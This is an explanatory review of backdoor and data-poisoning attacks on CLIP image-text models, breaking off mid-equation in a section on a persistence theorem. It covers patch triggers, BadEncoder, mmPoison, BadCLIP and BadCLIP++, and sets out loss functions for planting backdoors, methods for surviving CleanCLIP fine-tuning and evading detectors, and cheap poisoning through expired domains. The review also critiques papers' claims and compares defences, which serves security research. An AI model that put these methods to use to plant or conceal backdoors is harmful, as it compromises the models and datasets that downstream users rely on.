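# Backdoor attacks on CLIP since 2023: prompt-learning and concept-based methods compared

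## CLIP and the early patch-trigger attacks

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), released by OpenAI in 2021, is a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. People use it to classify pictures and to search image collections with a sentence, and developers build its image encoder into larger systems. A backdoor attack on CLIP plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when a picture carries a signal the attacker chose in advance. The model handles ordinary pictures about as well as before. In the standard demonstration, someone pastes a small checkered square onto a photograph of a dog, and the backdoored model labels the photograph "banana".

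The first attacks of this kind appeared in 2021 and used fixed patches like that square. Since 2023 attackers have moved on to optimising the patch, hiding the backdoor in learned prompts, or using ordinary visual concepts instead of a patch. But the early work established the terminology and the usual experimental set-up, and later attackers set out to beat CleanCLIP, a 2023 defence against those early attacks.

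### How CLIP compares images with text

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder $f$ turns an image $x$ into a vector, and the text encoder $g$ turns a text $t$ into a vector of the same length. Their similarity, written $\mathrm{sim}$, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet.

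Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of $N$ pairs the model computes all $N \times N$ similarities between images and captions. Only $N$ of these belong to true pairs, and training pushes those up and the rest down. The loss, usually called InfoNCE, is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x_j),\,g(t_j))/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x_j),\,g(t_k))/\tau}}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x_k),\,g(t_k))/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x_j),\,g(t_k))/\tau}}\right].
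$$

The first sum measures how well the model picks out each image's caption from all the captions in the batch, and the second measures how well it picks out each caption's image. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity change the model's probabilities. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable.

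A trained CLIP can classify images into categories for which it has had no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a banana". CLIP encodes the captions as $g(t_1), \dots, g(t_K)$ and assigns the image the probabilities

$$
p(y=i \mid x)=\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x),\,g(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x),\,g(t_j))/\tau}}.
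$$

CLIP predicts the category with the highest probability. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images.

The temperature matters for security because it turns small differences in similarity into large differences in confidence. Suppose the dog photograph has similarity 0.28 with the dog caption and 0.20 with the banana caption. At $\tau = 0.01$, the gap of 0.08 becomes a factor of $e^{8}$, so CLIP assigns "dog" roughly 3,000 times the probability of "banana". An attacker who shifts the image vector to reverse that gap gets "banana" with the same apparent confidence. Moving the text vectors could also change the answer, because they act as the weights of a linear classifier, but early attackers worked mostly on the image side.

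### The measures

In the dog example, the *backdoor* is the hidden behaviour planted in the model, and the *trigger* is the input feature that activates it, here the patch. The *target class* is the label the attacker wants, here "banana". The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples the attacker has altered or relabelled. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A successful attack leaves it almost unchanged, since a visible drop would raise suspicion.

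The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Write $x \oplus b$ for image $x$ with trigger $b$ pasted on, $y(x)$ for the true class, $\hat{y}$ for the prediction and $c^{*}$ for the target class. A careful version is

$$
\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\#\{x : y(x)\neq c^{*},\ \hat{y}(x\oplus b)=c^{*}\}}{\#\{x : y(x)\neq c^{*}\}}.
$$

This version of ASR excludes images that actually show bananas. Not every paper excludes them, and some papers average over many separately trained models while others report the result for a single model. Equal ASRs from different papers may therefore measure different things.

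### Patched images with false captions

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to plant a backdoor in a CLIP-style model. They did it by altering only the training data, and stressed that the attack required no new technical ideas. They overlaid a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard, less than 1% of the area of a 224 × 224 image, on a small set of training images. They paired each patched image with a caption about the target class, taken from captions already in the dataset. In their example, patched images of a dog, a car and a church all get captions about a banana. The patch is the only thing these images share, so the image encoder can lower its loss by mapping the patch to the region of the embedding space where banana captions lie.

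When a false pair enters the batch, training can lower the loss equally well by moving the image vector towards the caption vector or the caption vector towards the image vector. Only the first helps the attacker. Ordinary classifiers do not have this complication. Carlini and Terzis argued that a varied set of captions leads training to move the image vector, because changing how the model encodes one patch is simpler than changing how it encodes many different sentences.

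Their main experiments used Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million captioned web images. With 300 patched images, or 0.01% of the dataset, they reached an ASR of about 50% in zero-shot classification. Earlier attacks on supervised classifiers had needed to poison around 1% of the training data. A related attack, which uses no trigger and makes the model misclassify one particular image, succeeded 40% of the time with only three poisoned pairs out of 3 million. This success rate is the share of 32 separately trained models that gave the wrong label, and the backdoor experiment followed the same protocol.

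In the backdoored model, the embeddings of two unrelated images that both carry the patch have a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images, so the patch largely overrides the rest of the image. Carlini and Terzis also found that larger models were easier to backdoor than small ones. With 300 poisoned images, the attack worked about equally well whether the dataset held 50,000 examples or 3 million. This suggests that the number of poisoned images can matter more than their share of the dataset, though the literature almost always reports the share.

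Later replications measured a much higher ASR. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% at the same 0.01% poisoning rate with the same type of image encoder, a ResNet-50, and 99.8% at a 0.1% rate with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) reports 95.26% with only 75 poisoned images. Part of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Bansal and colleagues fixed "banana" as the target and wrote the false captions in the style of the zero-shot test, as "a photo of a banana", while Carlini and Terzis had deliberately avoided assuming knowledge of the test captions. The models in all these experiments were also weak by CLIP's standards. Huang and colleagues, who could still download only 2.3 million of the 3 million pairs, report ImageNet accuracies of about 15% and 17% for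 their two patch-backdoored models. Bansal and colleagues report about 19% for a model trained with 1,500 patched images.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could get poisoned pairs into a real dataset. The large public datasets consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed, and whoever buys such a domain decides which images later users receive. For 60 US dollars, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million pairs. The researchers knew of no real attack of this type. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets they examined have since adopted integrity checks that compare the downloaded file with the original.

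The owner of the domain controls the image but not the caption, whereas Carlini and Terzis assumed control of both. An attacker using this route would have to patch images whose captions already mention bananas, which is called a clean-label attack. This variant is less dependable than one that also changes the captions. When Huang and colleagues tested it at a poisoning rate of 0.07%, its success rate was 95.0% on the ResNet-50 but only 19.0% on the vision transformer.

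Huang and colleagues also found that a backdoor can arise without an attacker. One picture of a birthday cake, always with the same caption, appears 798 times in Conceptual Captions, about 0.03% of the dataset. They used a technique called trigger inversion to search for a pattern that would force the cake caption, and found one each in their own model and a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. When pasted onto ImageNet test pictures, the patterns succeeded 92.38% and 98.92% of the time, respectively.

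### Poisoning without a trigger

Carlini and Terzis had concentrated on the image encoder. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) turned to the text side with an attack now known as mmPoison. It targets an image search engine in which the user types a sentence and CLIP returns the images whose vectors lie closest to the sentence's vector. The attacker wants queries about sheep to return aeroplanes. The attack needs no trigger because it affects every sheep query, so by the usual definition it is poisoning rather than a backdoor.

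Yang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's released CLIP on data in which 125 pairs (0.08%) matched sheep captions with aeroplane pictures. An aeroplane picture then appeared in the first ten results for 93.6% of unseen sheep queries, compared with 20.0% for a baseline of randomly chosen queries. When 0.24% of the pairs in a second dataset were poisoned, the same measure rose from 11.6% to 51.6%. Freezing either encoder during fine-tuning weakened the attack slightly but did not stop it, which shows that the attack can work by changing the text encoder alone.

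Two simple defences worked well here. One was to discard training pairs that a separate, clean CLIP scored as badly matched. The other was to fine-tune the poisoned model on clean data, which reduced the 93.6% to 3.2% after only 50 training steps. Patch backdoors were far more resistant to these defences.

### Altering a released encoder

All of these attackers tamper with data and leave the training to the victim. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, gave the attacker more. Theirs starts from a finished, clean image encoder $f$, fine-tunes it into a backdoored encoder $f'$, and publishes the result for others to download. The attacker needs a collection $D$ of unlabelled images and at least one reference image $r$ of the target class, say a photograph of a banana. For a single target, BadEncoder minimises $L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$, with

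$$
L_0=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x\oplus b),f'(r)\big),\quad
L_1=-\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(r),f(r)\big),\quad
L_2=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x),f(x)\big).
$$

The term $L_0$ pulls the embedding of every patched picture towards that of the banana photograph. $L_1$ keeps the banana photograph's embedding where the clean encoder put it, so that classifiers still recognise it as a banana. $L_2$ keeps the embeddings of all unpatched pictures in place, which preserves clean accuracy. In a test on a smaller encoder, the full loss gave an ASR of 99.73%. Removing $L_0$ cut this to 9.48%, and removing $L_1$ cut it to 59.15%. Without $L_2$, the model lost a third of its accuracy and the attack also failed, because classifiers using the damaged encoder no longer recognised the reference image.

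BadEncoder, applied to OpenAI's CLIP with a plain white square as the trigger, reached zero-shot ASRs of 99.82% on German traffic signs, 99.96% on STL10 (ten classes of everyday objects) and 100% on house numbers. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in each case. The house-number result overstates the backdoor's effect, because the clean model already gave the target answer on 53.55% of the same patched pictures. Few papers report this baseline. It was about 2% and 10% on the other two datasets, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the effect there.

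The defences of the time did badly. Jia and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method, on three backdoored classifiers, and it detected none of them. Huang and colleagues later adapted it for the birthday-cake trigger.

### Three threat models

A threat model states what the attacker controls and what the defender can see. Work on CLIP uses three.

In one threat model, used by Carlini and Terzis, the attacker poisons web data by adding a few image-text pairs to a huge dataset, but has no control over the training. The defender owns the dataset and runs the training, but does not know which pairs are poisoned, or whether any are.

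In the second case, the attacker releases a compromised model. In BadEncoder, the attacker may be the original developer or a third party who republishes an altered copy, and can use any loss function. The defender receives only the weights, and there may be no poisoned dataset to inspect because the attacker does not need to make one.

In the third scenario, the attacker supplies a compromised adaptation. Many users leave CLIP frozen and train only a small add-on for their own task. In prompt learning, the add-on is a few input vectors for the text encoder that replace words such as "a photo of a". Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, considered a customer who buys this service from a malicious provider. Their attack, Prompt BadCLIP, is distinct from another attack named BadCLIP, which optimises a visible patch. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) assumes a similar customer, who hands over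 private data and gets back a tuned model. In these cases, the defender may have a clean copy of CLIP and still end up with a backdoored classifier.

Papers do not always keep the three apart. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes an attacker who can only poison a small share of the data, but lists community checkpoints and outsourced training among the places where this happens. A dishonest trainer can do far more than poison data, as BadEncoder showed five years earlier. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) also mixes them in its experiments. It assumes an attacker with no control over training, but saves computing power by poisoning an already trained CLIP through fine-tuning instead of training one from scratch. This shortcut is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a backdoor added late sits in the network in the same way as one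 learned from the start.

Defenders can act at three points. Those with the training data can look for suspicious image-text pairs and remove them before training. Those with the model weights can test them for a hidden trigger or train the model further to erase it. Those running the finished model can check or alter each image before CLIP classifies it.

### CleanCLIP

CleanCLIP defends a model by changing its weights. Bansal and colleagues assumed that the defender has a poisoned CLIP and a modest set of clean image-caption pairs, but knows nothing about the trigger. The obvious defense is clean fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the clean pairs with CLIP's usual loss. This had undone the mmPoison attack within 50 steps, but it reduced the attack success rate of a patch trigger only from 99.94% to 99.8%.

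This is probably because clean data can correct only one of the two false associations. Each clean image-caption pair that mentions sheep helps correct a model that has confused sheep with aeroplanes. No clean image contains the attacker's patch, so training on clean data never corrects the association between the patch and "banana".

Bansal and colleagues therefore added a second loss that never compares images with text. The procedure runs as follows.

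1. Take a batch of clean pairs $(x_j, t_j)$.
2. Make an altered copy $\tilde{x}_j$ of each image with standard image augmentations, and an altered copy $\tilde{t}_j$ of each caption with small changes of wording.
3. Compute the usual loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ between images and captions.
4. Compute a loss within each modality, which pulls every image towards its own altered copy and away from the copies of other images, and treats captions likewise:

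$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x_j),f(\tilde{x}_j))/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x_j),f(\tilde{x}_k))/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(g(t_j),g(\tilde{t}_j))/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(g(t_j),g(\tilde{t}_k))/\tau}}\right].
$$

5. Update both encoders to reduce $\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$.

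The new term makes the image encoder organise images by appearance, regardless of their captions. The patch relied on a link between image and caption, which weakens as the encoder relearns its features from how the images look.

The original test used a ResNet-50 CLIP trained on Conceptual Captions, with 1,500 poisoned images (0.05% of the data) and "banana" as the target. The defender had 100,000 clean image-caption pairs. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of triggered ImageNet images from other classes that the model classifies as "banana".

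| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no defence | 19.06 | 99.94 |
| Fine-tuned with the usual CLIP loss only | 18.49 | 99.8 |
| Fine-tuned with the within-modality loss only | 13.05 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuned with both (CleanCLIP) | 18.10 | 10.46 |

The within-modality loss erases the backdoor, and the usual loss keeps the model from forgetting how images relate to captions. Bansal and colleagues also measured how far a trigger moves a picture's vector, using a faint pattern blended over the whole image. On a scale where 0 means two vectors point in the same direction and 2 means they are at a right angle, the distance between a clean picture and the same picture with the trigger was 1.62 in the poisoned model. CleanCLIP reduced it to 0.57, not far from the 0.4 of a model trained without poisoned data.

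CleanCLIP also tests its defense on OpenAI's own CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The model was first poisoned by fine-tuning it on data with 1,500 patched images. Applying the defense with 250,000 clean pairs then cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 94.6% to 17%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

These were good results for a first defence, but they left a fair amount of room for improvement. With 1,000 classes to choose from, an ASR of 10% is still about a hundred times what random guessing would give. The result also depended heavily on the clean data. The patch's ASR was 50.32% with 50,000 pairs instead of 100,000, and 29.31% with 100,000 pairs from a different dataset, MSCOCO. Subtle triggers were easier to remove than the visible patch, which was the hardest. The ASR of WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, fell to 0.16% with only 10,000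 pairs.

Fine-tuning the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images worked better than CleanCLIP and reduced the patch attack's ASR to 0%. But it needs task-specific labels, which many CLIP users do not have.

CleanCLIP is applied without knowledge of the trigger, so it can't penalise the trigger directly. It works only to the extent that retraining on natural images disturbs what the trigger relies on. An arbitrary checkerboard relies on a shortcut that natural images don't reinforce. A trigger might survive if it is tied to features that clean fine-tuning preserves, or if it withstands the augmentations in step 2. *Perturb and Recover* later introduced structured triggers designed to withstand those augmentations, and by then other attackers had begun to optimise the patch itself.

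## Optimised patch triggers and rewritten captions

An attacker who expects a defence like CleanCLIP can choose a patch that CLIP already associates with the target class, such as "banana", before poisoning, which leaves much less for clean fine-tuning to correct. Siyuan Liang and co-authors developed two attacks based on this idea, in 2024 and 2026. They say the second survives all nineteen defences they tried, but their tables only partly support this. A third attack, ToxicTextCLIP, leaves the images unchanged and rewrites the captions.

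### Dual-embedding BadCLIP

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) published the first attack as *BadCLIP*, the same title Bai and colleagues used for their paper on prompt learning. Dual-embedding BadCLIP assumes an attacker like BadEncoder's, who takes OpenAI's released CLIP, fine-tunes it on partly poisoned data and puts the result online. Because the fine-tuning uses CLIP's ordinary loss, the attacker could also publish the poisoned dataset and wait for victims to train on it.

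The attack is designed to withstand two defences, detection and fine-tuning on clean data. Detectors look for differences between a suspicious model and a clean one, so poisoning should change the weights as little as possible. Fine-tuning relies on clean data contradicting the poisoned data, so the features of poisoned pictures should resemble those of clean pictures of the target class, in this case bananas. Further training on real bananas then has little to overwrite. Liang, Zhu and colleagues derive both observations from Bayes' rule by treating poisoning and defence as successive updates to a distribution over weights, but neither observation depends on that derivation.

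Each observation leads to a loss for the patch $b$. At this stage the clean encoders $f$ and $g$ stay frozen and only the patch changes. On the text side, let $t_i^{*}$ be a real caption about bananas and $t_j$ the captions in the batch:

$$
L_t=-\sum_i\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x_i\oplus b),\,g(t_i^{*}))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x_i\oplus b),\,g(t_j))/\tau}}.
$$

This loss is the image-to-text half of CLIP's loss, with a patched picture as the query and a banana caption as the right answer. Lowering it moves the embeddings of patched pictures towards those the clean model already gives banana captions. The later poisoning then needs only a small change in the weights to finish linking the patch to banana captions.

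On the image side, let $r_i$ be a photograph of a real banana and $d$ a distance between embeddings:

$$
L_p=\sum_i d\big(f(x_i\oplus b),f(r_i)\big),\qquad L_n=-\sum_i d\big(f(x_i\oplus b),f(x_i)\big).
$$

Lowering $L_p$ draws patched pictures towards banana photographs, and lowering $L_n$ pushes them away from unpatched pictures of other things. The full objective is

$$
L=L_t+\lambda_1\max(0,\;L_p+\lambda_2L_n+\eta).
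$$

The maximum switches the image-side term off once patched pictures are closer to bananas than to the unpatched originals by a set margin $\eta$.

Once the patch is final, the attackers paste it onto training pictures and give each one a real caption about bananas. They use a mix of pictures that clean CLIP nearly classifies as bananas, pictures it scores as very unlike bananas, and random ones.

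In the main experiment, the attacker poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions (0.3%) with a patch covering about 0.5% of the picture. The defender had 100,000 clean pairs. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of triggered ImageNet test pictures that the model labels "banana". *GARD* (2026), a later defence tested against this attack, excludes pictures that actually show bananas. With 1,000 equally common classes, excluding them changes the ASR by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

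Before any defence, dual-embedding BadCLIP had a success rate of 98.81%, slightly above the 96.34% of BadNets, a standard fixed-patch attack. Clean fine-tuning lowered BadNets to 64.52% but dual-embedding BadCLIP only to 92.50%. CleanCLIP lowered them to 17.13% and 89.60%. The BadNets figure is almost exactly the 17% that Bansal and colleagues reported for a patch on OpenAI's model, so the defence seems to have run properly. TrojVQA, an attack borrowed from visual question answering, was the best older rival and kept 44.30%. Fine-tuning on clean captions from a different source, SBU, did not help the defender much either, leaving dual-embedding BadCLIP at 87.21%.

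Both losses contribute. After CleanCLIP, the attack success rate was 74.47% for a patch trained with the text-side loss alone, 65.24% with the image-side loss alone, and 87.56% with both. The choice of pictures added another two percentage points.

The results tables of both the 2024 paper and its successor leave the clean model's ASR blank, so they don't show how often an untouched CLIP already predicts "banana" when the optimised patch is present. This baseline matters more here than for a checkerboard trigger, because the attackers tuned the patch on the untouched model. Liang, Zhu and colleagues describe the ideal case as a patch that causes the misclassification without any poisoning. Part of the 98.81% may therefore come from an ordinary adversarial patch effect, which erasing the backdoor might not remove. In later results, however, several defences bring the same attack below 2%,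 which would be unlikely if the patch worked well on any CLIP.

There is less evidence on detection. DECREE, a detector for poisoned encoders, searches for a pattern that makes the encoder produce similar embeddings for all images. A pattern with a relative size below 0.1 suggests a backdoor. The clean encoder scored 0.167 and dual-embedding BadCLIP 0.136, while four other backdoored encoders scored between 0.017 and 0.054. Dual-embedding BadCLIP therefore evaded detection, but this result rests on a single score. The 2026 follow-up reports detection rates, apparently over ten models per attack, since every rate is a multiple of ten. DECREE flagged 30% of the dual-embedding models and 20% of the BadEncoder models. By this measure, the optimised patch evades detection no better than BadEncoder, which predates DECREE.

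Many developers discard CLIP's text encoder and train a linear classifier, or linear probe, on the image features. Ordinary patches fail in that setting. BadNets had an ASR of 0.18% on ImageNet, and the other rivals did worse. Dual-embedding BadCLIP still had an ASR of 99.14%, or 66.40% if the defender applied CleanCLIP first. This is probably because its image-side loss, $L_p$, moves the embeddings of patched images close to those of real banana photographs, which the classifier has learned to recognise. False captions move them towards the embedding of the text "banana", which the classifier never uses.

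*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* tested the attack in a different set-up, with a ViT-B/16 encoder, ten classes and 10% of the training pictures poisoned. CleanCLIP reduced the attack's ASR from 98.80% to 61.10%, and CleanerCLIP, a successor that also trains on deliberately altered captions, reduced it to 19.87%. The backdoor was less durable in this outside test than in the original experiment, even though the poisoned share was over thirty times larger.

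### What BadCLIP++ changes

Liang, Jing and colleagues extended the attack in *BadCLIP++* (February 2026). They saw two weaknesses in earlier work. A filter can easily spot a poisoned pair whose caption doesn't match its image, such as a street scene with a caption about bananas, and clean fine-tuning gradually removes a backdoor when poisoned pairs are rare.

The patch is now a black-and-white grid that resembles a QR code, placed at random in the picture. People are used to seeing QR codes in photographs, and a black-and-white pattern survives printing better than a coloured one.

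The attackers also insert a phrase about the target class at a random point in the original caption, instead of replacing the caption as before. For example, "a man riding a horse on the beach" might become "a man riding a ripe banana a horse on the beach". Liang, Jing and colleagues call such captions natural, which overstates how well they read. But the merged caption still mostly matches the picture, and an automatic filter checks the match.

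A merged caption is less clearly about bananas, which weakens the attack. To compensate, the attackers select which image-caption pairs to poison. They add pairs one at a time, each time choosing the pair that brings the average embedding of the merged captions closest to that of real banana captions.

Two new losses replace the image-side loss for the patch. Write $\bar v$ for the average embedding of $n$ patched pictures and $\bar v^{*}$ for the average embedding of real banana photographs. Then

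$$
L_{\text{T2T}}=\frac1n\sum_i\lVert f(x_i\oplus b)-\bar v\rVert^2,\qquad
L_{\text{MPE}}=\max\big(\lVert\bar v-\bar v^{*}\rVert^2-\epsilon,\,0\big).
$$

The first packs all patched pictures into a tight cluster, and the second moves the centre of that cluster to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the bananas. The older attack gave each patched picture its own positive and negative examples, so the result depended on which examples the attackers happened to draw.

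The remaining additions act on the model's weights while it trains on the poisoned data. For a poisoned picture $\hat x_i$ with merged caption $\hat t_i$, and with $\theta_n$ for the current weights and $\theta_n^{0}$ for the clean ones, they are

$$
L_{\text{ALIGN}}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(f'(\hat x_i),g'(\hat t_i))\big),\qquad
L_{\text{EWC}}=\sum_nF_n(\theta_n-\theta_n^{0})^2.
$$

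$K$ is the number of poisoned pairs, and $f'$ and $g'$ are the encoders being trained. $L_{\text{ALIGN}}$ links each poisoned image to its caption. $L_{\text{EWC}}$ (elastic weight consolidation) penalises drift from the clean weights, most heavily for weights with a large $F_n$, which estimates how much the clean task depends on each weight. Only an attacker who runs the training, rather than just poisoning the dataset, can add these two terms.

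### How BadCLIP++ fared against the defences

The experiments use OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, again with 1,500 poisoned pairs out of 500,000 and "banana" as the target. Liang, Jing and colleagues compared the attack with twelve other attacks, including dual-embedding BadCLIP, and tested nineteen defences. Eight of the defences repair the model or train it more safely, so ASR can be measured on the resulting model. The other eleven flag suspicious models, training pairs or test images.

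| Defence | BadNets ASR (%) | Dual-embedding BadCLIP ASR (%) | BadCLIP++ ASR (%) | BadCLIP++ clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.00 | 98.81 | 99.99 | 58.92 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 64.52 | 92.50 | 99.99 | 54.12 |
| CleanCLIP | 17.13 | 89.60 | 99.98 | 54.45 |
| CleanerCLIP | 38.77 | 1.61 | 96.32 | 53.22 |
| TSC | 93.89 | 96.57 | 99.99 | 55.51 |
| ABL | 96.56 | 99.68 | 99.91 | 45.62 |
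| UBT | 0.00 | 0.02 | 98.67 | 57.20 |
| RoCLIP | 91.06 | 90.13 | 97.05 | 57.03 |
| SafeCLIP | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 15.21 |

According to the abstract, the ASR stays above 99.90% under all nineteen defences and clean accuracy drops by less than 0.8%. The table contradicts both claims. The ASR exceeds 99.90% under only four of the eight defences listed. It is between 96% and 99% under CleanerCLIP, UBT and RoCLIP, and SafeCLIP removes the backdoor. Clean accuracy drops by less than 0.8 points only before any defence is applied, from 59.69% to 58.92%. After each of the eight defences, the backdoored model is at least 0.88 points less accurate than a clean model given the same defence.

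SafeCLIP succeeded, but it reduced even an unpoisoned CLIP to 20.94% accuracy, which few users would accept. Liang, Jing and colleagues make this point in the body of the paper. It is a fair reason to discount the defence, but the abstract is still inaccurate.

Surviving TSC, ABL or RoCLIP is weak evidence of a strong attack, because these defences hardly stop even BadNets. CleanCLIP and UBT do stop it. UBT, which looks for suspicious training pairs and makes the model unlearn them, held every rival attack's success rate below 5% but left BadCLIP++ at 98.67%. This is probably the paper's strongest result. Oddly, CleanerCLIP nearly eliminates dual-embedding BadCLIP, which CleanCLIP barely weakens, but handles the crude BadNets patch worse than CleanCLIP does. Which of these two defences is better therefore depends on the attack.

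An ablation, in which the experimenters add the new parts one at a time, shows where the persistence comes from.

| Version | No defence, ASR (%) | After CleanCLIP, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | 98.81 | 89.60 |
| With merged captions | 63.22 | 23.95 |
| Adding $L_{\text{MPE}}$ | 84.30 | 55.08 |
| Adding $L_{\text{T2T}}$ | 91.82 | 66.23 |
| Adding selection of pairs | 98.92 | 81.13 |
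| Adding $L_{\text{ALIGN}}$ | 99.99 | 99.98 |
| Adding $L_{\text{EWC}}$ (full attack) | 99.99 | 99.98 |

An attacker who only poisons data can use every component up to and including the selection of pairs. That version has an 81.13% success rate after CleanCLIP, below the older attack's 89.60%. Merged captions weaken the attack considerably, and the better patch recovers most of the lost strength, but reaching 99.98% requires $L_{\text{ALIGN}}$ and therefore control of the training. The 81.13% figure is the relevant risk for someone maintaining a web-scale dataset, and the 99.98% figure for someone downloading an unknown checkpoint. There is no such breakdown for CleanerCLIP or UBT, so it is unclear whether the data-only version would work against them at all.

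The merged captions make the poisoned data harder to find, but only slightly for two of the three filters. DAO, the outlier detector that Huang and colleagues proposed, found 68.38% of the poisoned examples, compared with 72.82% for dual-embedding BadCLIP. A filter that uses a vision-language model to check whether picture and caption agree found 58.21%, compared with 64.35%, and wrongly flagged 29.43% of the clean pairs. The third filter, PSBD, found 0.30%, compared with 92.80%.

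The results for detectors that examine each picture at test time are more confusing. They are reported as the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher normally means better detection, but Liang, Jing and colleagues say that lower is better. One detector, BDetCLIP, scores 17.41% on BadCLIP++. Triggered pictures made up 30% of the test, so random guessing would score about 30%, and ranking every triggered picture last would score about 17%. The 17.41% is so close to that minimum that BDetCLIP most likely separates triggered from clean pictures almost perfectly, but with the sign of its score reversed. If so, it detects BadCLIP++ easily. In the text accompanying the table, Liang, Jing and colleagues praise BDetCLIP's performance but also say that BadCLIP++ reduces all the detectors to near-random levels.

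Two of the twelve attacks compared with BadCLIP++, VLTrojan and mmPoison, had ASRs of only 2.69% and 2.86% before any defence. VLTrojan targets models that generate text in response to instructions. The mmPoison attack, as Yang and colleagues designed it, has no trigger. Liang, Jing and colleagues added one but poisoned only pictures of cats, so it can't be expected to work on all of ImageNet. Because both attacks had failed before any defence was applied, their low ASRs after CleanCLIP are not evidence that BadCLIP++ is more robust.

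The new table also reuses many of the 2024 paper's results for older attacks, and one row seems to have been copied into the wrong columns. For SIG, which overlays faint stripes, the new table lists 80.38% after clean fine-tuning and 30.89% after CleanCLIP, but the 2024 paper gives those figures for no defence and clean fine-tuning.

The linear-probe comparison with dual-embedding BadCLIP is harder to excuse. On ImageNet, BadCLIP++ reached 87.43% and the older attack 76.00%. This gap of 11.4 points, or 15% relative, matches the advantage claimed in the abstract. But the 2024 paper reported 99.14% for the older attack on the same test, with nearly the same clean accuracy. If that figure is right, BadCLIP++ is the weaker attack on this test. The two teams, which share a first author, may have trained the linear classifier differently, but the newer paper does not explain the discrepancy.

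BadCLIP++ usually leads by more on other datasets. Its linear-probe ASR on CIFAR-10 was 47.80%, compared with 8.06% for its predecessor. The experimenters used a substitute class for datasets without a banana class, which can make the results misleading. On a dataset of pet breeds, BadCLIP++ scored 72.91% with the substitute, but all the rival attacks scored between 55% and 72%, including those that fail everywhere else.

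BadCLIP++ also used patches optimised on the ResNet-50 model to poison four other vision-language models, with linear-probe ASRs from 76.92% to 98.74%. In a physical test, the researchers printed the patches as stickers, put them on fruit, vegetables and household goods, and photographed them with phones. BadCLIP++ succeeded 65.03% of the time, compared with 17.86% for BadNets and 0% for dual-embedding BadCLIP. These are good results for an attacker, but they fall short of the average ASR above 99% that the paper's introduction describes across the architectures and real-world scenarios.

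### What the persistence theorem proves

Liang, Jing and colleagues also give a two-step argument, which they call the first theoretical proof that a backdoor persists through clean fine-tuning.

The first step is to show that the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss do not oppose each other if $m>\kappa(G)\,\varepsilon$. Here $m$ is the distance between the average embeddings of banana pictures and other pictures, $\varepsilon$ is a bound on the distance between the cluster of patched pictures and the bananas, and $\kappa(G)$ measures how unevenly changes in the weights move the embeddings. Intuitively, when the embeddings of patched pictures lie among those of banana pictures, teaching the model about bananas also teaches it about patched pictures.

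The second step concerns one update. Suppose the defender takes a step of size $\eta$ along the negative clean gradient $g_{\text{ft}}$. With $g_{\text{bd}}$ for the gradient of the backdoor loss and $\kappa_{\text{bd}}$ for a bound on that loss's curvature, the backdoor loss changes by

$$
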